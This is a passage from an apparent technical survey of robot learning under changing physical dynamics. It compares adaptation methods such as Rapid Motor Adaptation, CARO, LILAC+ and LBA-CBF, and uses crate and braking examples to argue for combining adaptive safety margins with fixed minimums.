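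Drawing the parameters once per episode, as the performance theorems also assume, leaves out how they change during the episode. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) point out that real payloads shift and actuators fatigue during a task, and they distinguish conditions imposed by the surroundings from those that depend on the robot's own behaviour, such as battery charge. If motor strength is only drawn at random, training gives the policy no incentive to spare the motors, because hard use never weakens them.

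Simulating gradual change only partly solves the problem. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026), actuator strength decays exponentially towards a minimum from one episode to the next. This resembles slow wear, but the strength stays constant within each episode, and its decay doesn't depend on how hard the robot works.

A safety margin contains even less information. A bound of 0.1 m/s on the model error covers any combination of rain, wear and load that keeps the error below that value. The engineer doesn't have to foresee the cause, which is an advantage, but the controller can't use the bound to predict what will happen next.

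### Two crates that move alike

Suppose a robot pushes a crate of mass m across a floor with a force F. Friction reduces the acceleration by μg, so

a = F/m − μg.

The crate has a mass of 5 kg, and μg is 2 m/s². A push of 20 N therefore accelerates it at 20/5 − 2 = 2 m/s².

Rain then adds 3 litres of water to the open crate, raising its mass to 8 kg, and wets the floor, lowering μg to 0.5 m/s². The same push still accelerates the crate at 20/8 − 0.5 = 2 m/s². But a crate released at speed v slides v²/(2μg), so at 1 m/s the dry crate slides 0.25 m and the wet one slides 1.0 m. If the robot releases the crate at that speed half a metre from the edge of a loading dock, the dry crate stops in time but the wet one falls off.

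| Crate | Acceleration at 20 N | Acceleration at 40 N | Slide after release at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg, dry floor | 2.0 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² | 0.25 m |
| 8 kg, wet floor | 2.0 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 1.0 m |
| 5 kg, wet floor | 3.5 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² | 1.0 m |
| 8 kg, dry floor | 0.5 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 0.25 m |

A disturbance observer with a model of the dry 5 kg crate would estimate zero disturbance both before and after the rain. More recordings of the same 20 N push wouldn't help, because every combination of mass and friction with μg = 20/m − 2 produces the same acceleration. A 40 N push would distinguish the two crates. Doubling the force raises the acceleration by 4 m/s² for the dry crate and 2.5 m/s² for the wet one, and dividing the extra 20 N by these increases gives masses of 5 kg and 8 kg. But the robot has no obvious reason to try a different push, since the crate is moving as the model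 predicts.

Independent randomization would draw all four combinations in the table equally often. Suppose crates only reach 8 kg when it rains, so a robot that lifts an 8 kg crate must be on a wet floor. In independently randomized training, half of the 8 kg crates stand on dry floors, so a policy can't learn to treat the weight as a warning of a wet floor. It could learn this if the engineer simulated the rain.

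If a fixed margin is large enough, the controller doesn't need to distinguish the crates. Releasing every crate 1 m from the edge is safe in both kinds of weather and wastes 0.75 m when it is dry. But the engineer has to base that margin on the most slippery floor the robot might meet. Errors measured during the 20 N push would suggest that no margin is necessary.

### Comparing simulators during a task

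Mass and friction can be hard to infer in real contact, even when their effects differ. *Real-World Deployment of Massively Parallel Sampling-Based MPC for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that had to push a T-shaped block into a target position and orientation. The controller repeatedly simulated many candidate command sequences and built its next movement from the best ones.

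To randomize during operation, they divided the candidates among eight simulators with different physical parameters. Each simulator tested 160 candidates, and the controller made a new plan five times a second. It then compared the block's observed pose with each simulator's earlier prediction and gave simulator i a weight proportional to

exp(−errorᵢ/σ²),

where σ sets how sharply the weight falls as the error grows. Simulators that predicted the block's movement well should therefore have gained influence over the next plan.

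When the simulators differed in mass and friction, the weights were unstable and drifted towards the heavy, high-friction simulators. Dierking and colleagues explain that, over such a short interval, the block's movement depended much more on when the arm made contact and on the forces the simulator used to stop the arm and block overlapping than on mass and friction.

The errors also favoured simulators with heavy blocks, because a prediction of little movement is rarely far off. Suppose the arm touches the real block slightly later than predicted, so the block moves only 1 mm. A simulator with a light block might predict 20 mm and be wrong by 19 mm, while one with a heavy block might predict 3 mm and be wrong by 2 mm. The heavy-block simulator's weighting then increases, even if the real block is light.

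The contact margin, the distance at which a simulator starts to treat the arm and block as touching, gave a clearer signal. It varied by up to 1 cm in either direction. The weights moved towards larger margins when the arm turned the block and towards smaller ones when it pushed straight. On the real arm, randomizing this margin improved the block's final pose, but adjusting the weights was only slightly better than keeping them equal, and the difference was not statistically conclusive.

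This failure is weak evidence about randomized training in general. Dierking and colleagues note that reinforcement learning in simulation can average out contact noise over thousands of episodes, whereas their controller had to estimate mass and friction from a single interval. But more data does not guarantee a correct estimate, as the wrong friction value in the TRON 1 experiment showed.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

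A policy with memory can combine evidence from many steps, and training can teach it which patterns matter. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed an influential version of this idea, Rapid Motor Adaptation, for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. It works as follows:

1. In simulation, a network called an encoder receives 17 true values, including the payload, the friction and the strength of each motor. It compresses them into eight numbers, z, which the policy uses along with the robot's state. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.
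2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to predict z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. During this training the simulated robot walks with the module's own estimates, even when they are poor, so the data include stumbles.
3. On the real robot, the adaptation module replaces the encoder. It updates its estimate of z ten times a second, while the policy acts 100 times a second.

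The training also drew new parameters within episodes, rather than the usual once per episode. Each step had a 0.4% chance of a new draw, or about one every 2.5 seconds. In the simulated tests the chance was 1%, or about one per second. The policy therefore trained on sudden changes, but these were random and had no simulated cause.

| Method | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Randomization without adaptation | 62.4% |
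| Estimates of the 17 physical values | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| True value of z | 76.2% |

The adaptation module thus achieved about 80% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of z would have brought. On hardware, with plastic wrapped around its feet to make them slip more, the robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one recorded run, it started to slip after about two seconds, and the estimate of z then changed. The robot recovered its gait, but the estimate stayed at its new value while the floor remained slippery. The estimate therefore reflected a lasting condition as well as the slip.

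However, z describes how the robot should change its behaviour and need not identify what happened to the robot. Kumar and colleagues chose this design partly because different parameters can have identical effects on the robot's motion. This is fine when conditions that produce the same motion also call for the same action, but the two crates produce the same motion and the wet one needs an earlier release.

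In the crate example, suppose z were the sliding distance. The adaptation module learns to minimize its squared error, so if both crates were equally likely, its best estimate would be the average, 0.625 m. A robot that released each crate at that distance from the edge would leave the dry one 37.5 cm short and send the wet one 37.5 cm too far. The policy would also have had little reason to learn the revealing 40 N push, because it received the true z during training.

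A policy trained with its own memory from the start can learn to run such tests. Kumar and colleagues gave the history directly to a single policy, but it walked unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation.

### Physical values or learned summaries

Later researchers disagree about whether a history-dependent policy should estimate physical values. *TAM* (2026) compared several ways of adapting a robot arm's torques in a simulated pushing task. A version that predicted physical parameters from history succeeded in 59 of 100 trials, and one that predicted a learned summary of those parameters succeeded in 70. A network trained directly to correct the torques did better than both.

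*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) found that a controller can perform better with estimates based on its recent history than with the true parameters. On a simulated two-legged walker, Rapid Motor Adaptation earned a reward of 4,930 with these estimates and 3,389 with the true values. According to the paper, recent movement shows whether a foot is slipping at that moment, which a friction coefficient doesn't. History-based estimates can therefore improve control by responding to immediate effects, even if they don't identify the underlying condition more accurately.

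Estimates of physical values have an advantage over summaries of recent movement when a robot switches between policies. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (2025) trains a network to estimate payload mass, centre of mass and friction from the last 50 observations. It points out that the pattern of movement depends on the policy that produced it, while the physical values do not. A summary that works for a walking policy might be wrong for a running policy, but both can use an estimate that the payload is 3 kg.

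Such estimates can also be fast. In Byrd, Crandell and colleagues' *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025), a network with a separate parameter estimator came within 5% of the true value in a few simulated steps. Versions without one took more than 500 steps in one task or settled on wrong values. But each of the five tasks hid only one kind of parameter, such as friction, mass or motor strength, so none required the network to tell a heavy load from a slippery floor.

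### A sudden payload

A load that appears in mid-stride is a harder test of adaptation, because the recent history describes a robot that no longer exists. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CARO*, combined a learned policy with a disturbance observer to deal with such changes. The observer uses a simplified model of a four-legged robot in which the torso is fixed in place and nothing touches the feet. It calculates the residual

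r = M(q)q̈ + h(q, q̇) − τ,

where q contains the joint angles, M is the inertia, h covers gravity and motion-dependent forces, and τ is the commanded torque. The residual is the torque that the model can't account for at each of the 12 joints. It is never zero during walking, since the model leaves out the ground, but a payload changes its pattern.

Earlier controllers often used such an estimate to correct the torques directly. CARO instead gives it to the policy as an extra input, and the policy learns during training how to respond. The observer estimates r gradually from joint positions and speeds, which avoids measuring acceleration, since that would be noisy. With the settings Yang and colleagues used, the estimate takes about half a second to register 63% of a sudden change in r.

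Training for CARO and three other methods used added masses from −1 to 3 kg. The ordinary policy had no adaptation, and RL2AC combined a history encoder with an adaptive controller. In the test, 100 simulated robots walked forward at 0.8 m/s. After three seconds, each robot's torso mass jumped from 5.6 to 11.2 kg, an increase equal to half its normal total mass. The table gives approximate average errors.

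| Method | Speed error before | Speed error after | Turning error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 0.075 m/s | 0.125 m/s | 0.18 rad/s |
| RL2AC | 0.09 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 0.22 rad/s |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 0.09 m/s | 0.09 m/s | 0.13 rad/s |
| CARO | 0.08 m/s | 0.09 m/s | 0.07 rad/s |

With CARO, the robots recovered quickly and stayed on course best. Rapid Motor Adaptation had a similar average speed error, but its robots slowed more at first and differed more from one another. The residual rose at every knee, with the largest lasting changes in the rear legs, so the policy received evidence of both the load's size and its distribution.

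In a separate test at three times the normal torso mass, CARO crossed 10 m without falling in 64.5% of runs over five kinds of terrain, compared with 36.4% for Rapid Motor Adaptation and none for the ordinary policy. Averaged over all payloads, Rapid Motor Adaptation did better on rough slopes, with 74% success against CARO's 65%. This test used one trained policy per method, so it doesn't show how much results would vary if training were repeated.

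On the real robot, Yang and colleagues compared CARO only with the ordinary policy. CARO walked with an 8.5 kg payload, while the ordinary policy failed with 6.5 kg. CARO also landed safely from a 20 cm platform in all three attempts, and the ordinary policy fell every time. They tested the sudden doubling of mass only in simulation.

CARO handles the payload without identifying it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the residual combines all the unexplained torques and doesn't reveal contact forces, their locations or any physical parameter. A load on the robot's back and a person pressing down on it could produce similar residuals. To keep the robot upright, the controller mainly needs an estimate of how much more support the legs must provide. The difference between a load and a person matters more for planning ahead, since a person may let go at any moment.

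### Do history encoders learn causes?

Dai and colleagues criticize history encoders for learning correlations without a causal, predictive understanding of the dynamics. They argue that this leads to "reactive rather than anticipatory adaptation" under severe disturbances, but they say so in their review of earlier work and don't test it directly. In their own simulated comparison, a history encoder usually kept the robot walking. Their method did better, but it didn't anticipate the change either, because it retrained on recordings made afterwards.

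The criticism also overstates the difference between correlation and cause in simulation. When an engineer sets friction at random and independently of everything else, any difference in motion between slippery and rough floors is an effect of friction, as in a randomized experiment. An encoder trained on these runs learns to infer the friction setting from the motion it produced. The learned relationship can still fail when a different policy controls the robot, or when the real robot is subject to an effect that the simulator left out.

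Some experiments have looked for physical information inside the encoders. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) tested whether what a robot inferred from three failed attempts at one door could help it open a different-looking door with the same mechanism. Success would suggest that the robot had learned something about the mechanism that was not specific to the first door. The paper also reports that a linear readout can decode an object's centre of mass from the robot's internal estimate during real trials. This shows that the estimate contains the information, but doesn't prove that the policy uses it.

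*Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* describes an encoder that was trained with joint damping held constant, yet arranged new damping values in a consistent order when tested. It had apparently learned to represent resistance to motion in general. These results count against the view that encoders only memorize patterns from training. But a centre of mass or a damping value describes only the robot's present condition. None of these tests examined whether an encoder could distinguish a joint that is stiff because it is cold from one that is stiff because it is worn.

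The best evidence for the critics comes from events that can't be predicted from past sensor readings. Yao, Chang and Chen (2026), in *World Translation*, simulated a four-legged robot carrying a box in which a 5 kg ball rolled freely. A recurrent network that predicted the next sensor readings from past ones had an error of 0.298, compared with 0.148 for a method that also used the outcome of the same step in another simulator. A robot can't know that outcome beforehand, so the method can help improve a training simulator but can't provide a warning during operation.

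Yao and colleagues conclude that the difference reflects a limit of history itself, not of the network's capacity. They tested only one type of recurrent network, which is limited support for such a general conclusion, and a better network might narrow the gap. Still, their explanation is plausible for sudden contacts, because the earlier joint movements may contain no sign of a loose stone before the foot lands on it.

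### What a policy with memory could learn

A policy without memory cannot represent why the dynamics changed. It responds in the same way whenever its inputs are the same, so it can't distinguish the two crates while they move at the same speed. Its current inputs can sometimes show the effect of a change, such as legs sagging under a heavy load, but not the cause. A constant margin can't represent the cause either, because it is one number fixed before the robot starts.

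In principle, a policy with memory does not have this limitation. Suppose rain wets the floor within seconds but takes several minutes to fill the crate. Under a 20 N push, the crate's acceleration jumps from 2 to 3.5 m/s², then gradually returns to 2 m/s². A policy that remembers this rise and fall could infer that it rained, even though the final acceleration is the same as the initial one. If it were trained in a simulator that reproduced this sequence, it could learn to release wet crates earlier.

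It would need several minutes of memory, though. The half-second history in Rapid Motor Adaptation would eventually contain only a steady 2 m/s², not the earlier jump. The engineer would also have to think of simulating rain. A policy trained on rain, heat and wear might still misidentify spilled oil.

Existing experiments test only parts of this idea. Mráz and Biedenkapp changed a parameter during training episodes, using schedules of gradual drifts, repeated cycles and sudden jumps. In a racing game where a payload shifted the car's centre of mass sideways, policies that received no information about the payload's position scored 592 when trained on the best schedule and 104 when trained with a constant position. This comparison favours the schedules because it sets the best of many against a single alternative. All the tests also used constant conditions, so the results suggest that changing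 dynamics can make training more effective, but not that the policies could follow a change.

*DADP* (2026) did the reverse, training a history-dependent controller under constant dynamics and testing it with friction that drifted or jumped. The simulated walker scored 4,100 under constant friction and between 3,772 and 4,348 under the four schedules of changing friction. An encoder that keeps using recent data can therefore follow some changes it never trained on. But the friction coefficient never fell below 1.28, so the walker always had plenty of grip. Neither study simulated a cause that changes several parameters together.

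A policy that identifies the cause from its own motion can do so only after the motion changes. A robot driving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm between updates of Rapid Motor Adaptation, and a metre before the half-second history contains only data from the new floor. Even a correct estimate may therefore come too late, as it would for the braking robot that was already too close to the wall when the floor became slippery.

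To act earlier, the robot has to sense the cause or expect it. A camera may detect a puddle several metres ahead, and a temperature sensor can show that a motor is overheating before it loses torque. A robot about to pick up a box can prepare for the extra load. Either training or a constraint based on a forecast still has to connect these signals with the changes in dynamics that follow. Kumar and colleagues found that their robot, which had no camera, sometimes failed after sudden drops on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs. They concluded that a truly reliable walking robot would also need vision.

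## What can adjust a robot's limits as conditions change?

A camera that detects a puddle protects a robot only if something then lowers the robot's speed limit. Disturbance observers, and the rebuilt constraints that Zhang and colleagues tested on simulated arms, adjust the limits only after an unexpected force has begun to act. Other methods infer current conditions from recent experience and set the limits to match. Some also try to predict upcoming conditions.

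### LILAC+

Tomashevskiy introduced LILAC+ in May 2026 as a safety layer around a learned driving policy. In the test task, a simulated car has to merge onto a motorway while traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise change. Together, these make up the context. LILAC+ estimates the current context and predicts the next several from a record of how often each context has followed another. It assumes the current context will persist unless recent observations suggest a change.

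It then builds three constraints:

1. The context-based constraint sets requirements such as the gap to the car in front and the time to collision. These become stricter when LILAC+ predicts denser or more aggressive traffic.
2. The adaptation-speed constraint divides the predicted speed of change by the speed that the safety layer has recently coped with. If this ratio, ρ, exceeds 1, the requirements become stricter still.
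3. The soft-to-hard constraint turns what remains of a cost budget into a limit on the next action.

The third limit is

τ = (B/N) / (1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1)),

where B is the remaining budget, N is the number of steps left, R is the predicted risk, and α and β set how strongly the forecast matters. With a budget of 6 and 60 steps left, the basic limit is 0.1 per step. If α and β are both 1, a predicted risk of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.5 halve it to 0.05. A policy with only an overall budget could spend all 6 at once, but this limit prevents that.

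An action must satisfy all three constraints, so the strictest one sets the limit. If the policy's action violates any of them, LILAC+ substitutes a permitted action or a cautious fallback. Tomashevskiy compared LILAC+ with an unconstrained policy and with a single set of fixed constraints, using 30 runs under strongly changing conditions.

| Method | Unsafe steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
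| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

The fixed constraints produced most of the improvement. LILAC+ removed about two-thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by 8%. It also kept slightly less clearance overall than the fixed constraints, which suggests it concentrated that clearance where it mattered more.

However, LILAC+ read the current context directly from the simulator, so the experiment didn't test whether it could infer the context from driving. A real robot can't read the friction of the next tile this way. The predictor also relies on past transitions between known contexts, so it can't forecast an oil spill if its records contain only dry and damp floors.

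### Forecasts with an allowance for error

In September 2026 Tomashevskiy published a second method, which infers the context from the car's own experience. It uses three neural networks:

1. The first network summarizes the opening movements of each episode as a short list of numbers, which have no assigned physical meaning.
2. The second predicts this summary for at least the next ten episodes. Past forecast errors determine how large a region to draw around each prediction, so that the region contains the true context in, say, 95% of cases.
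3. The third makes a pessimistic prediction of the car's clearance at each coming step. Clearance is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed.

A filter then simulates many sequences of steering and braking. It accepts a sequence only if the predicted clearance stays at or above a fixed margin ε for the contexts it samples from the region. If no sequence passes, the car takes a cautious action such as braking in its lane.

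Tomashevskiy tested versions with some of these parts removed. The context had a 30% chance of changing between episodes.

| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Inferred context, no forecast | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast, no allowance for error | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

The forecast alone reduced the collision rate only from 2.74% to 2.03%. Adding a margin for forecast errors reduced it to 0.21%. The method therefore still depends heavily on a margin, although the margin's size changes with recent forecast errors.

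The benefit held whether the context changed more often or less often. Without the filter, collision rates ranged from about 5% to 19%, and with it they never exceeded 1%. The paper also reports reductions of 92% to 97% on three road layouts absent from training. But the figures printed for the motorway layout equal the averages of the merging results, so two rows may be swapped. If so, the reduction on the motorway would be 87%.

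These tests provide little evidence about how the filter would handle a floor that becomes wet during a run, because the context stayed constant within each episode. The filter also checks the tenth step ahead against the context forecast for the tenth episode ahead, so it partly guards against conditions that can't arise before the current episode ends.

If the regions miss the true context with probability α, and each clearance prediction is too optimistic with probability q, the method guarantees that the car keeps a clearance of at least ε for n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq. With α = 5%, q = 1% and n = 10, that is 85%. Over 100 steps the same calculation gives no useful bound, since the 15% risks for each of the ten 10-step periods add up to more than 100%. An unfamiliar cause can also make the real error rates much higher than α and q.

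Tomashevskiy used no real robot for either method, and neither set of tests varied friction, payload or compliance.

### A shield for policies that adapt from history

Some policies can use information from earlier episodes as well as recent steps to adapt to a new task without changing their network weights. This is called in-context reinforcement learning. Even when given its remaining cost budget, such a policy may choose an action likely to exceed it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on each action.

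Several networks use the history so far to estimate each candidate action's total future cost, and the shield uses the highest estimate. If this exceeds the remaining budget, the shield multiplies the action's weight by exp(−excess). With a budget of 5 left, an action with a predicted cost of 7 keeps e⁻², or about 14%, of its weight. The policy can still choose that action, so the limit is soft. A stricter version that excluded such actions gave similar results in most tasks.

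Kwon and colleagues tested the shield in five simulated tasks. For a four-legged walker, it raised average reward from 248 to 324 and reduced cost from 1.34 to 0.34. For a two-legged runner, it reduced cost from 1.84 to 0.35, but reward also fell, from 253 to 154. The runner's predicted states had the largest errors, which may have made the shield too cautious.

In two navigation tasks, the shielded policy at first incurred more cost than the same policy without the shield, and incurred less only from the second or third episode. A robot that can adapt only after a fall or two may break before it benefits. The tasks varied the positions of goals and obstacles, or the target speed, but not the robot's physics. Kwon and colleagues proved that in one step the budget margin can shrink by no more than the errors in the predicted cost and state, but new dynamics could increase both errors.

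### Learning on the robot under a cost limit

Josifovski and colleagues trained a policy in randomized simulation with a cost limit, then continued training it on a real KUKA arm with a limit one-tenth as high. Each update only reduces cost when the measured cost is well above the limit, and only raises reward when it is well below. Near the limit, the update combines the two aims and removes the parts that work directly against each other.

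A further penalty discourages the policy from forgetting its earlier training:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)².

Here θᵢ⁰ is the value of a network weight at the end of simulation, θᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ measures how strongly that weight influenced the policy's actions in the randomized simulators, so weights with a small Fᵢ can change freely.

In a reaching task, when the policy adapted for reward alone, the arm sped up, overshot its target and hit its joint limits. With the cost limit, average cost fell to the stricter level, partly because the arm approached some targets more slowly. Without the penalty on forgetting, the policy specialized in its current target and did worse on the others. In a grasping task, 100 practice attempts at one object position raised the success rate on the real arm from 20% to 60% and eliminated collisions and joint-limit violations in the final tests. These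 figures are averages over only five training runs.

The arm's physics differed from the simulator's but didn't change during the experiment. Josifovski and colleagues also assume that any later change stays within the original randomization range. Their method can't detect a change outside that range, such as TRON 1's 15 kg payload.

Continued learning also has to happen under the new conditions, including dangerous ones. An arm can stop at a software limit and try again, but a walking robot on oil may break. Retraining TRON 1 had the same drawback, as do margins fitted to data. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a four-legged Go2 stayed within its limits in four of five runs over a slippery, slanted ramp, where a filter that ignored disturbances consistently failed. But the margin came from 5,000 steps of data collected on that same ramp.

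### Stopping or handing over

A robot could instead stop when its training no longer tells it what to do. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study this for policies that imitate an expert. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions under the training dynamics. Under the changed dynamics, it has only the states the expert passed through. The basic version of their method, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

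1. Find the policies that reproduce every recorded action, and pick one of them to control the robot.
2. Use the recordings from the changed environment to choose a few of the other policies as validators.
3. Run the chosen policy until any validator would act differently, then stop.

For example, two driving policies may steer the same way on every dry road in the recordings but differently on ice. Their disagreement shows that the recordings don't determine how to steer on ice.

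A small set of validators is enough. If 19 validators and one rival policy are drawn at random from the same distribution, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen policy, so the chance that the rival alone disagrees first is at most 1 in 20.

Goel and colleagues prove that the policy rarely stops under the training dynamics, and that its expected cost before stopping under the changed dynamics is close to the expert's over the same steps. Collecting four times as many recordings from each environment roughly halves the bounds on both the stopping rate and the excess cost. There is no general limit on how often the policy stops under the changed dynamics, so the robot may stay safe but stop too often to be useful.

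They tested a simplified version only in simulation, on a lunar lander, with 30 recordings from windless landings and 30 from windy ones. With a suitable threshold, the lander seldom handed over control without wind and did so much more often with it. The expert had already landed in the wind, so for a robot on oil, somebody would first have to record an expert crossing the oil.

The basic guarantee excludes any cost after the policy stops, so a walking robot would satisfy it even if it halted with one foot in the air and then fell. Goel and colleagues also give a version in which the expert takes over and the guarantee includes the cost of the whole run. This version accounts for the danger of handing over in a hopeless position, but it requires an expert who can take control immediately, and few people could steady a stumbling robot by remote control.

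*Winning a Won Game* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a Go2 that jumps across a gap. A filter designed only to avoid failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. One designed to also reach the far side often got it across, but the robot could still fall as it landed. The most successful filter required the robot to land safely and stay safe afterwards, and it also worked on the real robot. The robot can't stop in mid-air, so any decision to stop has to come before take-off. To stop safely, a walking robot has to step into a stable stance, and those steps can also fail on a slippery floor.

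### Limits for every model that fits

A robot that can't stop needs limits that suit its present dynamics, even if it can't identify those dynamics exactly. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large bank of models with different parameter values. At each step, the software adds up each model's recent prediction errors and selects every model whose total is within a tolerance η of the lowest. The robot's command must satisfy the barrier condition for all the selected models.

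This approach can handle the two crates that moved alike. Under a 20 N push, a model of the 5 kg crate on a dry floor and a model of the 8 kg crate on a wet floor fit equally well. A controller that picks one model may pick the wrong one, whereas keeping both forces it to release the crate early enough for the wet floor, even though it doesn't know whether the floor is wet. The engineer still has to include a model of the wet-floor crate in the bank.

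AL-Sunni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone with 30% extra mass and a wind that reversed abruptly. The drone had to fly between obstacles to a goal from 26 starting points.

| Filter | Stayed safe | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% |
| Robust, fixed bounds | 100% | 0% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 62% |
| Force predictor (L1 adaptive) | 69% | 62% |
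| Robust adaptive | 88% | 88% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% |

The robust filter was safe only because the drone flew out of the arena almost immediately. The disturbance observer, the force predictor and the robust adaptive filter estimated the unknown forces but not how the payload changed the drone's response to thrust. LBA-CBF's models included that change, so part of its advantage may come from having better models to choose from.

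The method also worked on real robots. A small drone flew past an obstacle eight times while a fan pushed it sideways, and it never crossed the safety limit. With a fixed model, it crossed the limit in six of eight flights. The adaptive drone also stayed safe with a swinging payload, and the researchers then cut the rope in flight to test an abrupt change. A miniature race car using the method completed several laps on both slippery plastic tyres and rubber ones, but with the fixed model it crashed on each. The drone's models treated both payload and wind as a horizontal force, so the filter adapted without representing the cause.

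The software also adapted only after the change, since in the simulation it compared the models using the last five steps, or 0.1 seconds. The proof assumes that the filter keeps a model in which conditions are at least as bad as the real ones, and that it always finds a permitted command. The second assumption fails for the braking robot that is 0.34 m from the wall when the floor becomes slippery, because no permitted command exists.

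### When a wrong estimate loosens a limit

Adaptive limits can also start strict and relax as the robot learns. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), a quadcopter started with a small safe region around its position and revised it in flight. In an unmodelled airflow, a baseline that assumed the nominal dynamics let the quadcopter drift into a wall in every trial.

*Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (Vahs, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a drone carrying a weight on a cable of unknown length. The planner accepts a route only if it is safe for about ten cable lengths drawn from the current estimate. It also keeps a backup route that aims only for safety. At first the drone flew around the obstacles. After one lap it began to pass under one of them, and after two laps it also flew over another, without any collisions.

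When the model left out damping, the planner overestimated the cable's length and the drone never took these shortcuts. That error only made the flight take longer, but an underestimate could have let the weight hit an obstacle. The fuller model did underestimate the length, but the true value remained within the range of plausible lengths, so the planner still allowed for it. *Planning to Learn* (2026) also reserves room for the movements that future updates to the estimate will cause.

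Neither precaution helps if a wrong estimate has high confidence, as TRON 1's friction estimate did on the slippery floor. A fixed limit would not have changed in response to that estimate.

### A fixed minimum beneath an adaptive margin

An engineer can combine the two by letting the adaptive constraint become stricter than a fixed one but never looser. Suppose the 20 kg braking robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s. The fixed rule assumes a friction coefficient of 0.4, and the adaptive rule uses the current estimate μ̂. The combined rule reserves a stopping distance of

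v² / (2g · min(μ̂, 0.4)).

| True friction | Estimate | Distance needed | Adaptive rule alone | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.34 m | 0.34 m | 0.51 m |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.51 m | 0.34 m | 0.51 m |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.04 m | 2.04 m | 2.04 m |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.04 m | 0.34 m | 0.51 m |

On a dry surface, the fixed minimum adds 17 cm more than the robot needs. In the second case, it prevents a collision at about 1.2 m/s. When the robot correctly detects a very slippery surface, the adaptive part adds the distance that the fixed rule lacks. In the last case, the robot hits the wall under either rule because the surface is more slippery than the fixed rule assumes and the estimate doesn't reflect this.

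LILAC+ could include such a minimum as a fourth constraint, since it already applies whichever constraint is strictest. The fixed margin ε in the September method gives weaker protection, because the filter subtracts it from a forecast that may be wrong. If ε is 0.5 m and the network predicts 2 m of clearance where there is none, the filter still allows the action. In LBA-CBF, an engineer could permanently keep one pessimistic model in the set, even if it fits the recent data poorly. The proof would then cover any conditions no worse than that model, as long as a permitted command exists.

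If the fixed minimum covers the worst conceivable case, adapting brings no further benefit. With an assumed friction coefficient of 0.1, the braking robot would always reserve 2.04 m unless it detected an even more slippery surface. The minimum mainly has to cover changes that can happen before the estimate updates. Friction can change within a single step, so the minimum for friction should cover any surface the robot might meet without warning. An arm usually picks up a load at a known moment, so it can apply a stricter minimum just before it lifts and relax it after measuring the weight.
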